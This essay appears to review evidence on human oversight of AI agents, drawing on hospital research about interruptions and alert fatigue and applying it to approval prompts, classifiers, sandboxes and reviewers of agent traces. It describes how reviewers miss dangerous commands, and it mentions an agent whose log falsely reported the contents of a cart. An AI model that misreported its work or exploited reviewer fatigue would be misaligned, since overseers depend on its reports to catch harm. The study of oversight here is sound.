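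People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that this small gain came from fewer false alarms, since people wrongly rejected two good answers with the old interface and none with the new. They found no more errors with the new interface, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each, a miss rate of 46%.

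When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old. When they missed one, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old). Both differences are based on so few judgements that chance could explain them, but the rise in confidence is worrying.

### Why better light helped and a better display did not

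The size of the studies may be part of the explanation. Buchanan and colleagues had roughly 3,600 prescriptions at each light level, whereas the new interface was tested on 24 wrong answers. An experiment would need about 150 wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third cut in a miss rate of 46%. Even if the new display were as helpful as the lamps, this study would probably not have shown it.

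Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have evened out the results, since anyone who redoes the work depends less on the display. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

I think there is also a deeper reason.

Unlike a pharmacist, who sees the tablet itself under a lamp, a reviewer reading a trace sees the agent's account of what it did. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Making the log easier to read would not have corrected the false statement.

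The new interface had this weakness too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, it got a green tick. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A brighter lamp, by contrast, gives the pharmacist no indication that the prescription is correct. In discussing research on how people read agents' summaries, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) makes the related point that the question of what a summary contains comes first.

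Many of an agent's errors are omissions, such as a source it never consulted or a condition it never checked. One participant said it was possible to check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where people looked for flaws in a model's written reasoning, omitted steps were the hardest to detect. People who missed a flaw trusted the reasoning about as much as people who read a sound version. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were also often highly confident when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

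If this explanation is right, a clearer display should help most when the evidence of an error is on the screen but hard to find. Some participants said the highlighting led them to details they might have missed. For other errors, the reviewer needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's account, such as the contents of the cart or the original web page. The new interface offered some of this through screenshots and links, but the study did not test their effect separately from that of the ticks.

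The time saving could still be valuable if it holds up in a larger study. Saving forty seconds on each error found would let a busy reviewer examine some output that would otherwise go unchecked. But a reviewer who feels surer of a wrong answer is also less likely to recheck it, and the harm from that could outweigh the benefit of the saved time.

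## Interruption as a cause of error, and whether preventing it helps

Psychologists can explain quite well how an interruption leads to a mistake. It is much less clear how many mistakes interruptions cause in practice, or whether hospitals have prevented any by reducing interruptions.

### How an interruption becomes a mistake

Psychologists still rely on Altmann and Trafton's account in *Memory for goals* (2002). They define a goal as a mental representation of something a person intends to do, such as comparing the strength on a label with the strength on the doctor's order. People hold many goals in memory at once and act on the most active one. Altmann and Trafton give a goal's activation as ln(n/√T), where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since they formed it, here in tenths of a second. Activation rises quickly while someone concentrates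 on a goal and falls once they turn to something else.

In the model, a memory with activation below zero cannot be recalled unless something revives it. Suppose a nurse concentrates for a second and a half on the intention to check a dose, calling it to mind 15 times. Its activation is then about 1.4, but falls to about −0.5 during a one-minute phone call. Ten seconds before the call ends, the nurse forms a new goal, to look for a colleague's file, with the same effort. That goal has an activation of 0.4 when the nurse hangs up, so the nurse remembers to look for the file but not to check the dose.

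A cue, such as the open bottle lying next to the order, can revive the goal, but only if the nurse had the bottle and the goal in mind together before turning away. Altmann and Trafton therefore attach great importance to the few seconds between the first ring and picking up the telephone, when the nurse can still link the goal to something that will be there afterwards. Without a good cue, the nurse may forget to go back at all, or may go back to the wrong step and repeat or skip part of the task.

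Very short interruptions can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps in a fixed order, and the word UNRAVEL helped them remember the order. Each step was a simple question about a letter and a digit on the screen, such as whether one of them was red or yellow. About every six steps, the screen changed and the students had to type a few characters before continuing.

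When students were interrupted to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, they then went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without an interruption. Interruptions to type two letters took 2.8 seconds on average and raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The effect was gone by the second step after the interruption. After the longer interruptions, the most common mistake was to repeat the step they had just finished.

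Two details of the experiment matter for people who check things. Students who went to the right step after an interruption answered its question as accurately as before, so interruptions made students lose their place but didn't impair their judgement. Students also carried on with little or no hesitation, which suggests that people often don't notice they have resumed in the wrong place.

Forgetting over time cannot be the whole explanation, because the shorter interruption took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step keeps the next one ready in memory, and that looking away removes this support. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023) raises another possibility, that the mind actively suppresses a suspended goal. Longer interruptions do more harm under either explanation. In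 *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing a Procedural Task* (2019), people resumed at the wrong step after 22.3% of long interruptions and 6.8% of short ones.

People can adapt to interruption, but this can slow them down when they are not interrupted. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep task*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) interrupted some students 24 times and others 214 times during a similar exercise. The first group made sequence errors on 13.7% of the steps that followed an interruption, compared with 4% for the second group. But when they were not interrupted, the second group took 39% longer than the first over each step. Radović and colleagues think both differences arose because the second group was constantly preparing for an interruption.

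All these tasks required people to keep their place in a sequence. Interruption seems to harm a single decision less. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, people who were interrupted while making a decision chose no worse overall, apparently because they remembered part of what they had already learned and built on it. An interruption can therefore do more harm to a reviewer working through forty changed files than to one answering a single yes-or-no question.

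### What observers counted on wards and in a pharmacy

The best-known hospital figures come from Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010), *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*. The researchers observed 98 nurses at two teaching hospitals in Sydney during 4,271 drug administrations to 720 patients. Nurses were interrupted in 53.1% of these administrations. They made at least one clinical error, such as giving the wrong dose, in 25.3% of administrations without an interruption and 38.9% of those with three. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four.

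Even if the interruptions caused the whole difference, removing all three would have cut the clinical error rate in the worst-affected administrations by only about 35%, from 38.9% to 25.3%. In its summary of the research, Macquarie University (2011) calls interruptions "clearly only one contributor to errors".

The comparison is also not very representative, because only about 175 administrations, or 4% of the total, had exactly three interruptions. The published counts imply that nurses made a clinical error in 560 of the 2,266 interrupted administrations (24.7%), slightly less than the 25.3% for uninterrupted ones.

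Westbrook, Woods and colleagues nevertheless estimated that clinical errors rose by 12.7% with each interruption, and that differences between hospitals and nurses did not explain the rise. Both results can be right if their statistical model corrected for differences hidden in the raw counts, or if errors rise only when several interruptions come together. Another possibility is that some doses take longer and are more complicated to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions and more chances to make a mistake.

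The figures are more convincing for procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity. Nurses had at least one such failure in 69.6% of administrations without an interruption, 78.6% of all interrupted administrations (calculated from the counts), and 84.6% of those with three interruptions. The memory account predicts this pattern, because someone who resumes at the wrong place is likely to skip a step. Clinical errors may have risen much less clearly because skipping a check does no harm if the nurse has the right patient anyway.

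Experienced nurses made as many clinical errors as their colleagues and had more procedural failures. Erik Altmann and a colleague later found that experience can make people more likely to lose their place when interrupted. According to Medical Xpress' *Skilled workers more prone to mistakes when interrupted* (2017), skilled people perform the steps of a procedure faster, so the steps are closer together in memory and easier to confuse.

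Results from a pharmacy are weaker still. For a study published in 1999, Flynn and colleagues reviewed videotapes of hospital pharmacists that they had already used to study noise, and counted 2,022 interruptions. According to the Center for Health Design, 6.65% of the 1,143 interrupted sets of prescriptions contained an error, compared with 5.67% of the 1,551 uninterrupted sets. The difference was not statistically significant. If interruptions caused all of it, they produced about 11 of the 164 errors, or 7%.

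Flynn and colleagues did find an effect when they added up interruptions and errors over half-hour periods. But a half hour with many interruptions is usually a busy one, and they attributed the result to workload. They also suggested that interrupting a particular prescription might do little harm because a pharmacist who comes back to a half-filled prescription has to look it over to decide what to do next, and may discover a mistake.

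This fits the memory account better than it might seem to. Altmann and colleagues note that in most earlier experiments, interruptions slowed people without making them less accurate, and that many of these experiments gave people more to look at. With enough information in view, people can work out where they were instead of relying on memory. A pharmacist has the order, the label and the tablets on the counter, whereas the students had only a letter and a digit that looked much the same at every step. Altmann and colleagues also acknowledge that an interruption can refresh someone whose attention has begun to fade. That could matter for a reviewer who has seen nothing wrong for an hour.

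Diagnosing patients resembles reviewing more closely than giving them medicines does, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Sloane, Donkin and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which trainee radiologists were 12% more likely to make a diagnostic error in a final report if they had been interrupted. They also cite research on emergency doctors, who may take longer to reach a diagnosis after an interruption even when they are no less accurate.

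### An experiment with planted errors

Observers on a ward cannot tell whether interruptions cause errors or merely accompany them. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014) tested this by controlling the interruptions. They built a mock chemotherapy unit in Toronto, with actors as patients, relatives and colleagues, and asked 18 nurses to do seven tasks both with and without interruptions. Five tasks required the nurses to check something, and the researchers had planted one error for them to find. The other two involved giving a drug.

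About two months later, 19 nurses did the same tasks with the same interruptions, but had several aids. They checked medicines in a transparent booth and followed a fixed order of work. The software made them confirm each item and showed which were already checked. A visual timer helped them give injections at the right speed, and signs on the infusion pumps reminded them what to check.

| Task | Failed without interruptions | Failed with interruptions | Failed with interruptions and aids |
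|---|---|---|---|
| Check the name of the drug | 17% | 33% | 21% |
| Check the dose | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| Check the volume in a syringe | 50% | 89% | 58% |
| Check the volume set on a portable pump | 56% | 94% | 58% |
| Check the patient's identity | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| Inject a drug at the right speed | 44% | 89% | 32% |
| Set up and start an infusion pump | 0% | 39% | 5% |

Interruptions clearly caused errors in both tasks that involved giving a drug. Among the checks, they significantly affected only the two volume checks. Checks of the dose and of the patient's identity were no worse with interruptions than without, although a study of only 18 nurses could easily miss a moderate effect.

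Across the five checks combined, nurses missed 37% of the planted errors without interruptions and 54% with them. Interruptions therefore made a miss about 1.5 times as likely and accounted for about a third of the interrupted nurses' misses. That third is an estimate of c, the share of misses that bad conditions cause.

A real ward would gain less, because not every check there is interrupted. In earlier observations at the hospital's chemotherapy unit, nurses were interrupted 57% of the time when comparing a label with the electronic order. If the experiment's miss rates are right, preventing all those interruptions would reduce misses by about a fifth. This figure is rough, because it comes from a small simulation in which nurses knew they were being watched and met far more errors than usual. But it concerns people looking for other people's mistakes, so it is more relevant to AI oversight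 than the figures from Sydney.

The aids worked about as well as removing the interruptions. Nurses who had them missed 35% of the planted errors in the five checks, even though people interrupted them just as often. Prakash and colleagues think the software helped because it reminded nurses which checks they still had to do. The only aid for the identity check, asking nurses to read the patient's details aloud, made no difference.

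The improvement can't be attributed entirely to better working conditions. The second group also had half an hour of training, during which actors interrupted them as they practised. Software that makes a nurse confirm every item is also partly an extra check. Each nurse used several aids at once, so Prakash and colleagues could not say which aids had helped.

### Trials of preventing interruptions

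Hospitals have more often tried to prevent interruptions. *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions during medication administration* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial on eight wards of a hospital in Adelaide. On four wards, nurses wore a vest while giving medicines and learned ways to divert interruptions, and the researchers gave staff and patients information and reminders.

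At the start, nurses on the eight wards were interrupted 57 times per 100 administrations, and 88% of these interruptions were unrelated to the medicine. On the wards with vests, unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100. Compared with the other wards, and after adjusting for differences between wards, the reduction was 15 per 100.

The trial did not measure medication errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues advised hospitals to weigh the size of the reduction in interruptions, and its likely effect on errors, against the vests' cost and acceptability, and to compare the vests with other remedies. Nurses found the vests hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% of survey respondents wanted them to become hospital policy.

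If each interruption raises clinical errors by 12.7%, the figure from the Sydney study, preventing 15 interruptions per 100 administrations would likely lower them by about 1.9%. A ward with 25 errors per 100 administrations would then have about 24.5.

In 2011 the French health authority recommended similar vests, which Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues later tested in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (2021). They randomly assigned units in four hospitals to use vests and posters or to carry on as usual, and analysed results from 29 units. Nurses with vests made an error in 7.09% of 2,653 doses, compared with 6.23% of 3,373 doses for nurses without them. The difference was not close to statistically significant. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.192 and the results section gives 0.355, apparently from a different analysis.

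The two groups already differed before the vests arrived, with error rates of 4.94% in the units that would get them and 6.44% in the others. The rate then rose in the units with vests and hardly changed in the others. The trial gives no evidence that vests prevent errors, though the rise doesn't show that they cause them.

Reviews of the wider research are hardly more encouraging. Raban and Westbrook examined the available studies in 2014 and found that some measures reduced interruptions but error rates mostly stayed the same, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of *Are interventions to reduce interruptions and errors during medication administration effective?* (2016). Many of the studies had serious flaws. Raban and Westbrook warned hospitals against simply limiting interruptions, partly because patients' care depends on some of them.

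Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025) combined more recent results in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*. For low-cost measures that a ward can introduce itself, they calculated an odds ratio of 0.57, which would mean 43% lower odds of an error. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 1.09, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or none.

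Even that estimate is probably too favourable. Only two of the four studies behind it concerned interruptions: the French trial and a before-and-after study by Verweij and colleagues on three Dutch wards, where nurses wore tabards during drug rounds. Verweij and colleagues reported that errors fell by 66%, but Eze and colleagues entered the study with an odds ratio of 0.00, which must be a mistake because it implies that the tabards eliminated almost all errors. Technologies such as barcode scanning did better in the same review, with an odds ratio of 0.62 and a confidence interval entirely below 1.

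### Why the trials found so little

The simplest explanation of the French result is that the vests didn't stop the interruptions. Nurses wore them for 90% of the doses, yet the share of doses interrupted rose from 13.4% to 15.0%, while in the units without vests it fell from 23.8% to 20.8%. More than a quarter of the nurses who answered a survey thought the vest had made people interrupt them more often. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if interruptions stopped.

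Interruptions may also cause few errors of the kind the trial counted. During the main period of the French study, nurses made an error in 6.9% of the doses with an interruption and 6.5% of those without. If interruptions caused that small difference, removing all of them would have prevented errors in about four of the 398 doses that had errors.

However, Berdot and colleagues did not count doses given at the wrong time or failures to identify the patient. These were among the most frequent errors in the Dutch study, which reported a large improvement. The Dutch result is weak evidence because the study had no control group and covered only 313 administrations. Still, their French trial may have measured the wrong errors, since the memory account suggests that interruptions cause skipped steps, and skipped steps also rose most clearly in Sydney.

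A third possibility is that preventing interruptions reduces errors, but by too little for these trials to detect. Berdot and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 45% fall in errors, a figure they took from a study of barcode scanning. Scanning can physically stop a nurse from giving the wrong drug, and they later acknowledged that a vest is not a barrier of that kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25 errors per 100 administrations to 24.5, a trial would need more than 100,000 administrations in each group. Hospitals are unlikely to run a trial that large, and few would think such a small improvement worth the trouble.

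The French trial's failure to reduce interruptions is enough to explain its result, but not why interruptions and errors were so weakly related in the same hospitals or in Flynn's pharmacy. The Toronto experiment shows that interruptions can cause many errors when they arrive during a demanding task. On an ordinary ward, where most doses are routine and the nurse can see what remains to be done, they probably cause a modest share of errors. If so, a hospital that prevents a third of interruptions will prevent only a small fraction of its errors.

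### The approval prompt as interruption and check

Most of the interruptions in Adelaide had nothing to do with the medicine, so a ward could try to prevent them without losing a safeguard. Removing an approval prompt would spare a developer an interruption, but it would also remove a safeguard, because the developer could no longer refuse the action.

Of the hypothetical agent's 1,000 actions, ten were harmful, and its reviewer missed five of those. If interruptions caused a third of the misses, as in the Toronto experiment, removing the interruptions and keeping the prompts would let the reviewer catch one or two more. Removing the prompts without replacing them would let all ten through. An automated check that replaced them would have to stop more than five of the ten to do better than the distracted reviewer. Having fewer prompts would also help the developer's own work, but a count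 of the agent's uncaught errors would not include that benefit.

According to the memory account, an approval prompt should do most of its harm when the developer returns to their earlier task after answering. For example, a programmer halfway through changing the same function in six files may skip the fourth. Answering the prompt is a single decision, and interruption seems to do fairly little harm to single decisions.

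But the decision is only as good as the developer's memory. To judge whether deleting a folder is reasonable, they have to recall what they asked the agent to do and what it has already done. They made that request perhaps twenty minutes ago and have since been thinking about something else. In that sense, every prompt requires them to resume the suspended task of supervising the agent. Someone with four agents has four such tasks, which may be similar enough to confuse.

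The risk to oversight should be greatest when a prompt from one agent arrives while the developer is checking another's work. This is close to the situation in Toronto, where nurses had to answer a question in the middle of a check. An interrupted reviewer can lose their place in a long list of changes and skip a file without noticing. In this situation, fewer or better-timed prompts could plausibly lower the miss rate for the work under review, even if they did not reduce the fatigue caused by repeated approvals.

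Unlike a patient in pain who needs a nurse during a procedure, a paused agent can usually wait, because the action it wants to take has not happened yet. The software could hold a prompt until the developer finishes a file or stops typing, but this causes delay, which grows with the number of agents waiting. It is also unclear how much people benefit from better timing. Altmann and Trafton cite one experiment in which people did better when they controlled the timing of interruptions, and weak evidence from another that this control made no difference.

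Some hospitals sort messages by urgency, so that a doctor gets a call about an emergency and a text about anything that can wait until later in the day. Sloane and colleagues describe a trial in which this reduced the number of interruptions. A similar rule for agents might show a prompt immediately if the agent is blocked on something important and batch the rest. But a person who faces thirty requests at once may not read them all carefully.

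A short warning may help too. Sloane and colleagues report that as little as two seconds to prepare can make some tasks easier to resume. A small signal before the prompt takes over the screen would give the developer time to finish a line or make a note. This would be easy to add, but it is unlikely to prevent many errors by itself.

The aids in the Toronto experiment suggest accepting interruptions instead and making it easier to recover from them. A review tool could mark the files the reviewer has already examined and, after a prompt, return the reviewer to the same line. The prompt could show the developer's original request and the last action they approved. The file marks should record what the reviewer has checked, not what the agent reports having done. Otherwise they could encourage false confidence, as the green ticks in the checklist interface may have done.

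All of this is extrapolated from studies of nurses, pharmacists and students, none of whom were supervising an AI system. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask programmers to work on a task of their own while an agent sends them approval prompts, a few of them for harmful actions. Every programmer would get the same prompts, but for half the programmers, the software would hold each prompt until a natural pause in their work. The researchers would then count the harmful actions each group approved and the mistakes it made in its own task. Because both groups would answer every prompt, any difference between them would come from the interruptions rather than from the loss of a check.

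## Fatigue and habitual approval when there are too many decisions

Holding approval prompts until a natural pause in someone's work does not reduce the number of decisions they have to make. A developer who has approved 80 harmless requests since the morning may approve the next one without reading it, even if it is well timed. Hospital researchers call this alert fatigue, and people who build AI agents call it approval fatigue.

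The terms "fatigue" and "habitual approval" each cover several processes. Attention is limited, so a person with more requests to judge can give less to each. People also learn from experience, and someone whose last thousand requests were harmless has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A response repeated often enough can also become automatic, so that the person clicks "approve" before taking in the words.

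The right remedy depends on why people approve requests too readily. If they run out of attention, fewer requests or more reviewers should help. If they have learned that requests are nearly always harmless, they need to see fewer harmless ones in particular. If habit is the main problem, a prompt that looks unfamiliar might be enough.

### Reminders and drug warnings in clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these explanations. They examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. In that time the clinics' software displayed about 1.27 million reminders, such as one that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about allergies or drug interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19%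 of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

If overload causes fatigue, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated work or a larger number of uninformative alerts. If clinicians simply get used to an alert, they should accept it often at first and less often as the months pass.

The results partly supported the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. (This is a relative fall, so an acceptance rate of 20% would become 14%.) Acceptance also fell by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. But the number of patients or visits made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination,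 and patients who came late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere.

People sometimes get used to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to messages about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. In their own data, however, repeating an alert for the same patient seemed to matter more than how long the alert had been in use.

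Even that result may have little to do with fatigue. Clinicians who refused a reminder the first time refused 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had first accepted it. A doctor with a good reason to refuse a reminder in March probably still has it in June. Clinicians who see many repeats would therefore accept fewer reminders even if they read every one carefully. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted reminders more often, which is evidence against the overload explanation.

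A bigger problem is that acceptance is a poor measure of accuracy. Many refusals are correct, and the study had no way to identify which ones. The same problem affects an apparent success that Ancker and colleagues mention. After a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. That share could have fallen without pharmacists reading any of the remaining alerts more carefully. If they had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

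Another small study they cite is more useful because experts judged which overrides were mistakes. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. This supports the idea that harmless requests can hide a serious one.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The company often cites users' high approval rate, which was 93% in earlier figures and 97% by August 2026, as a sign of this fatigue. But if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, so a high approval rate alone cannot show that people have stopped reading them.

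In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permission requests. About a third of the survey respondents skimmed the requests, a fifth approved them by default, and just under half believed they read them carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

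Three quarters of the same people said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and almost two thirds said they did so when a request was unexpected. They seem to have been saving their attention for requests that looked dangerous more than approving out of blind habit, and this works as long as no dangerous request looks routine.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, also found signs that developers ration their attention between tasks. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more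 freely, but the finding gives little reason to expect that warning people will make them review actions more closely.

Self-reports probably understate inattention, and review records are ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper attributes this mainly to habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect as closely as before. However, reviewers who inspect just as closely will also comment less if the code has fewer faults. To distinguish habituation from a response to better code, researchers need to know which items deserved rejection.

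### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Before it changed Claude Code's default, Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

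The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reported how many commands only one of the two had blocked, and the other two numbers in this table follow from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People clicking through prompts would have added very little protection beyond the classifier. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier blocked alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

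Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with fatigue or habit.

The effect looks much smaller when measured as misses. Testers early in a session missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, and those late in a session missed about 95%. If the length of the session caused the whole difference, it accounted for 12 of every 95 late misses, or about 13%. In the Toronto experiment with nurses, interruptions accounted for about a third. Most of the testers' misses must have had some other cause, because testers were already approving most of the dangerous commands near the start of a session.

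Session length may not have caused the difference. Anthropic does not say that it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also get through more of them, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the beginning. The comparison could also understate the effect of answering many prompts, because professional testers may have answered thousands before the study and may not have been fresh even at the start of the session.

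The 13.6% figure is also weak evidence of how developers behave at work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real damage. Developers would presumably read more carefully if their own database were at stake. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The result therefore means little without a false alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

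Data from real work show the same pattern but also have weaknesses. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they tend to use manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both forms of review were equally good.

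### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, sending them more requests could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out for an agent whose actions first pass through an automated filter. The filter gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. The chance that the person judges a dangerous action correctly is

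r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests the person has reviewed so far and C is their capacity. Up to C requests, the reviewer catches every danger. Each further request then lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is fully reliable at the 25th request. At the 50th, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 50%. At the 65th it is 1 − 0.02 × 40, which is the minimum of 20%.

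Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and varied how many the filter escalated.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating all actions is worse than escalating about two thirds of them. The filter lets some dangerous actions run, but the reviewer catches more of the ones it escalates.

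Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The curve's starting point, rate of decline and minimum are all invented rather than measured, so the table shows only that more review could make a system less safe.

The result also requires a filter that is better than chance at leaving out safe actions. If the filter chose actions at random, reviewing more of them would always catch more of the dangerous ones, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five of them.

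Turan's set of actions is also unusual, since two thirds of them count as dangerous. The hypothetical agent with 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, is closer to ordinary use. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 looks at all 1,000, and the harmful ones are evenly spread. Under the model, the reviewer catches 2.4 of the ten on average. If a filter instead escalates 50 actions that include eight of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches seven of those eight, and three harmful actions get through instead of between seven and eight. Even a filter whose 50 actions included only three of the ten harmful ones would do better than full review.

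These numbers overstate how well the reviewer would do, because they are based on someone who makes no mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. At that rate, a person who reviewed the 50 filtered actions would catch one or two of the eight harmful ones. Filtering would still help, but far less than in the model.

### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

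*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

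| How participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Approved only the actions a model had selected | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote standing rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Participants who saw fewer prompts did not block more unrequested actions. The comparison between the first two groups is especially discouraging, because the model forwarded all seven unrequested actions to the second group and filtered out only requested ones. Participants should have refused seven of every ten prompts in the second group, compared with seven of 18 in the first. If people become careless because most prompts are harmless, the second group should have been more careful, but it blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions. That difference is small enough that it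 could be due to chance.

Eighteen prompts in two or three minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue in a developer's eighth hour of work. The unrequested actions were also mild, and some participants may have welcomed them. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that shortening an already short list of prompts will improve attention.

### Standing rules and repeated requests

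The most familiar way to reduce the number of prompts is an allow-list, a set of actions that the agent may take without asking. Some entries add almost no risk. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets an agent read and search files freely because those tools cannot change anything. Users can add their own entries, such as a command that formats code.

An approval rule also covers cases its writer never thought of. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, warn that "always allow" options relieve fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do. Software that offers such a rule after several approvals can make this worse. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect tiredness instead of a settled preference, and approvals given out of tiredness are a poor basis for a permanent rule.

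In Yan's experiment, the rules themselves did little direct harm. For each of four kinds of action, participants could tell the assistant to allow it, ask first or never take it, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically. Participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions put to them, compared with 40% among people who wrote no rules and were shown every action. Writing rules may have made participants feel already protected, but the experiment could not establish this, and some of the people in that group joined after random assignment had ended.

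The study of New York clinics suggests a narrower target of not repeating the same question to the same person. A coding agent may run the same tests after every edit, and a developer who has allowed them once gains little from a tenth request. But the same command can do different things at different times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. If the agent has edited the script since the last approval, approving the same command again allows different code to run.

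### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so most actions no longer need anyone's judgement. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write to the project folder, but blocks network access unless the user permits it. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, 100 prompts would become 16, which is within a capacity of 25 for the reviewer in Turan's model.

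A great advantage of sandboxes is that they don't depend on anyone noticing a danger. Anthropic calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. An agent can still ruin what is inside the sandbox, including work the developer has not saved elsewhere.

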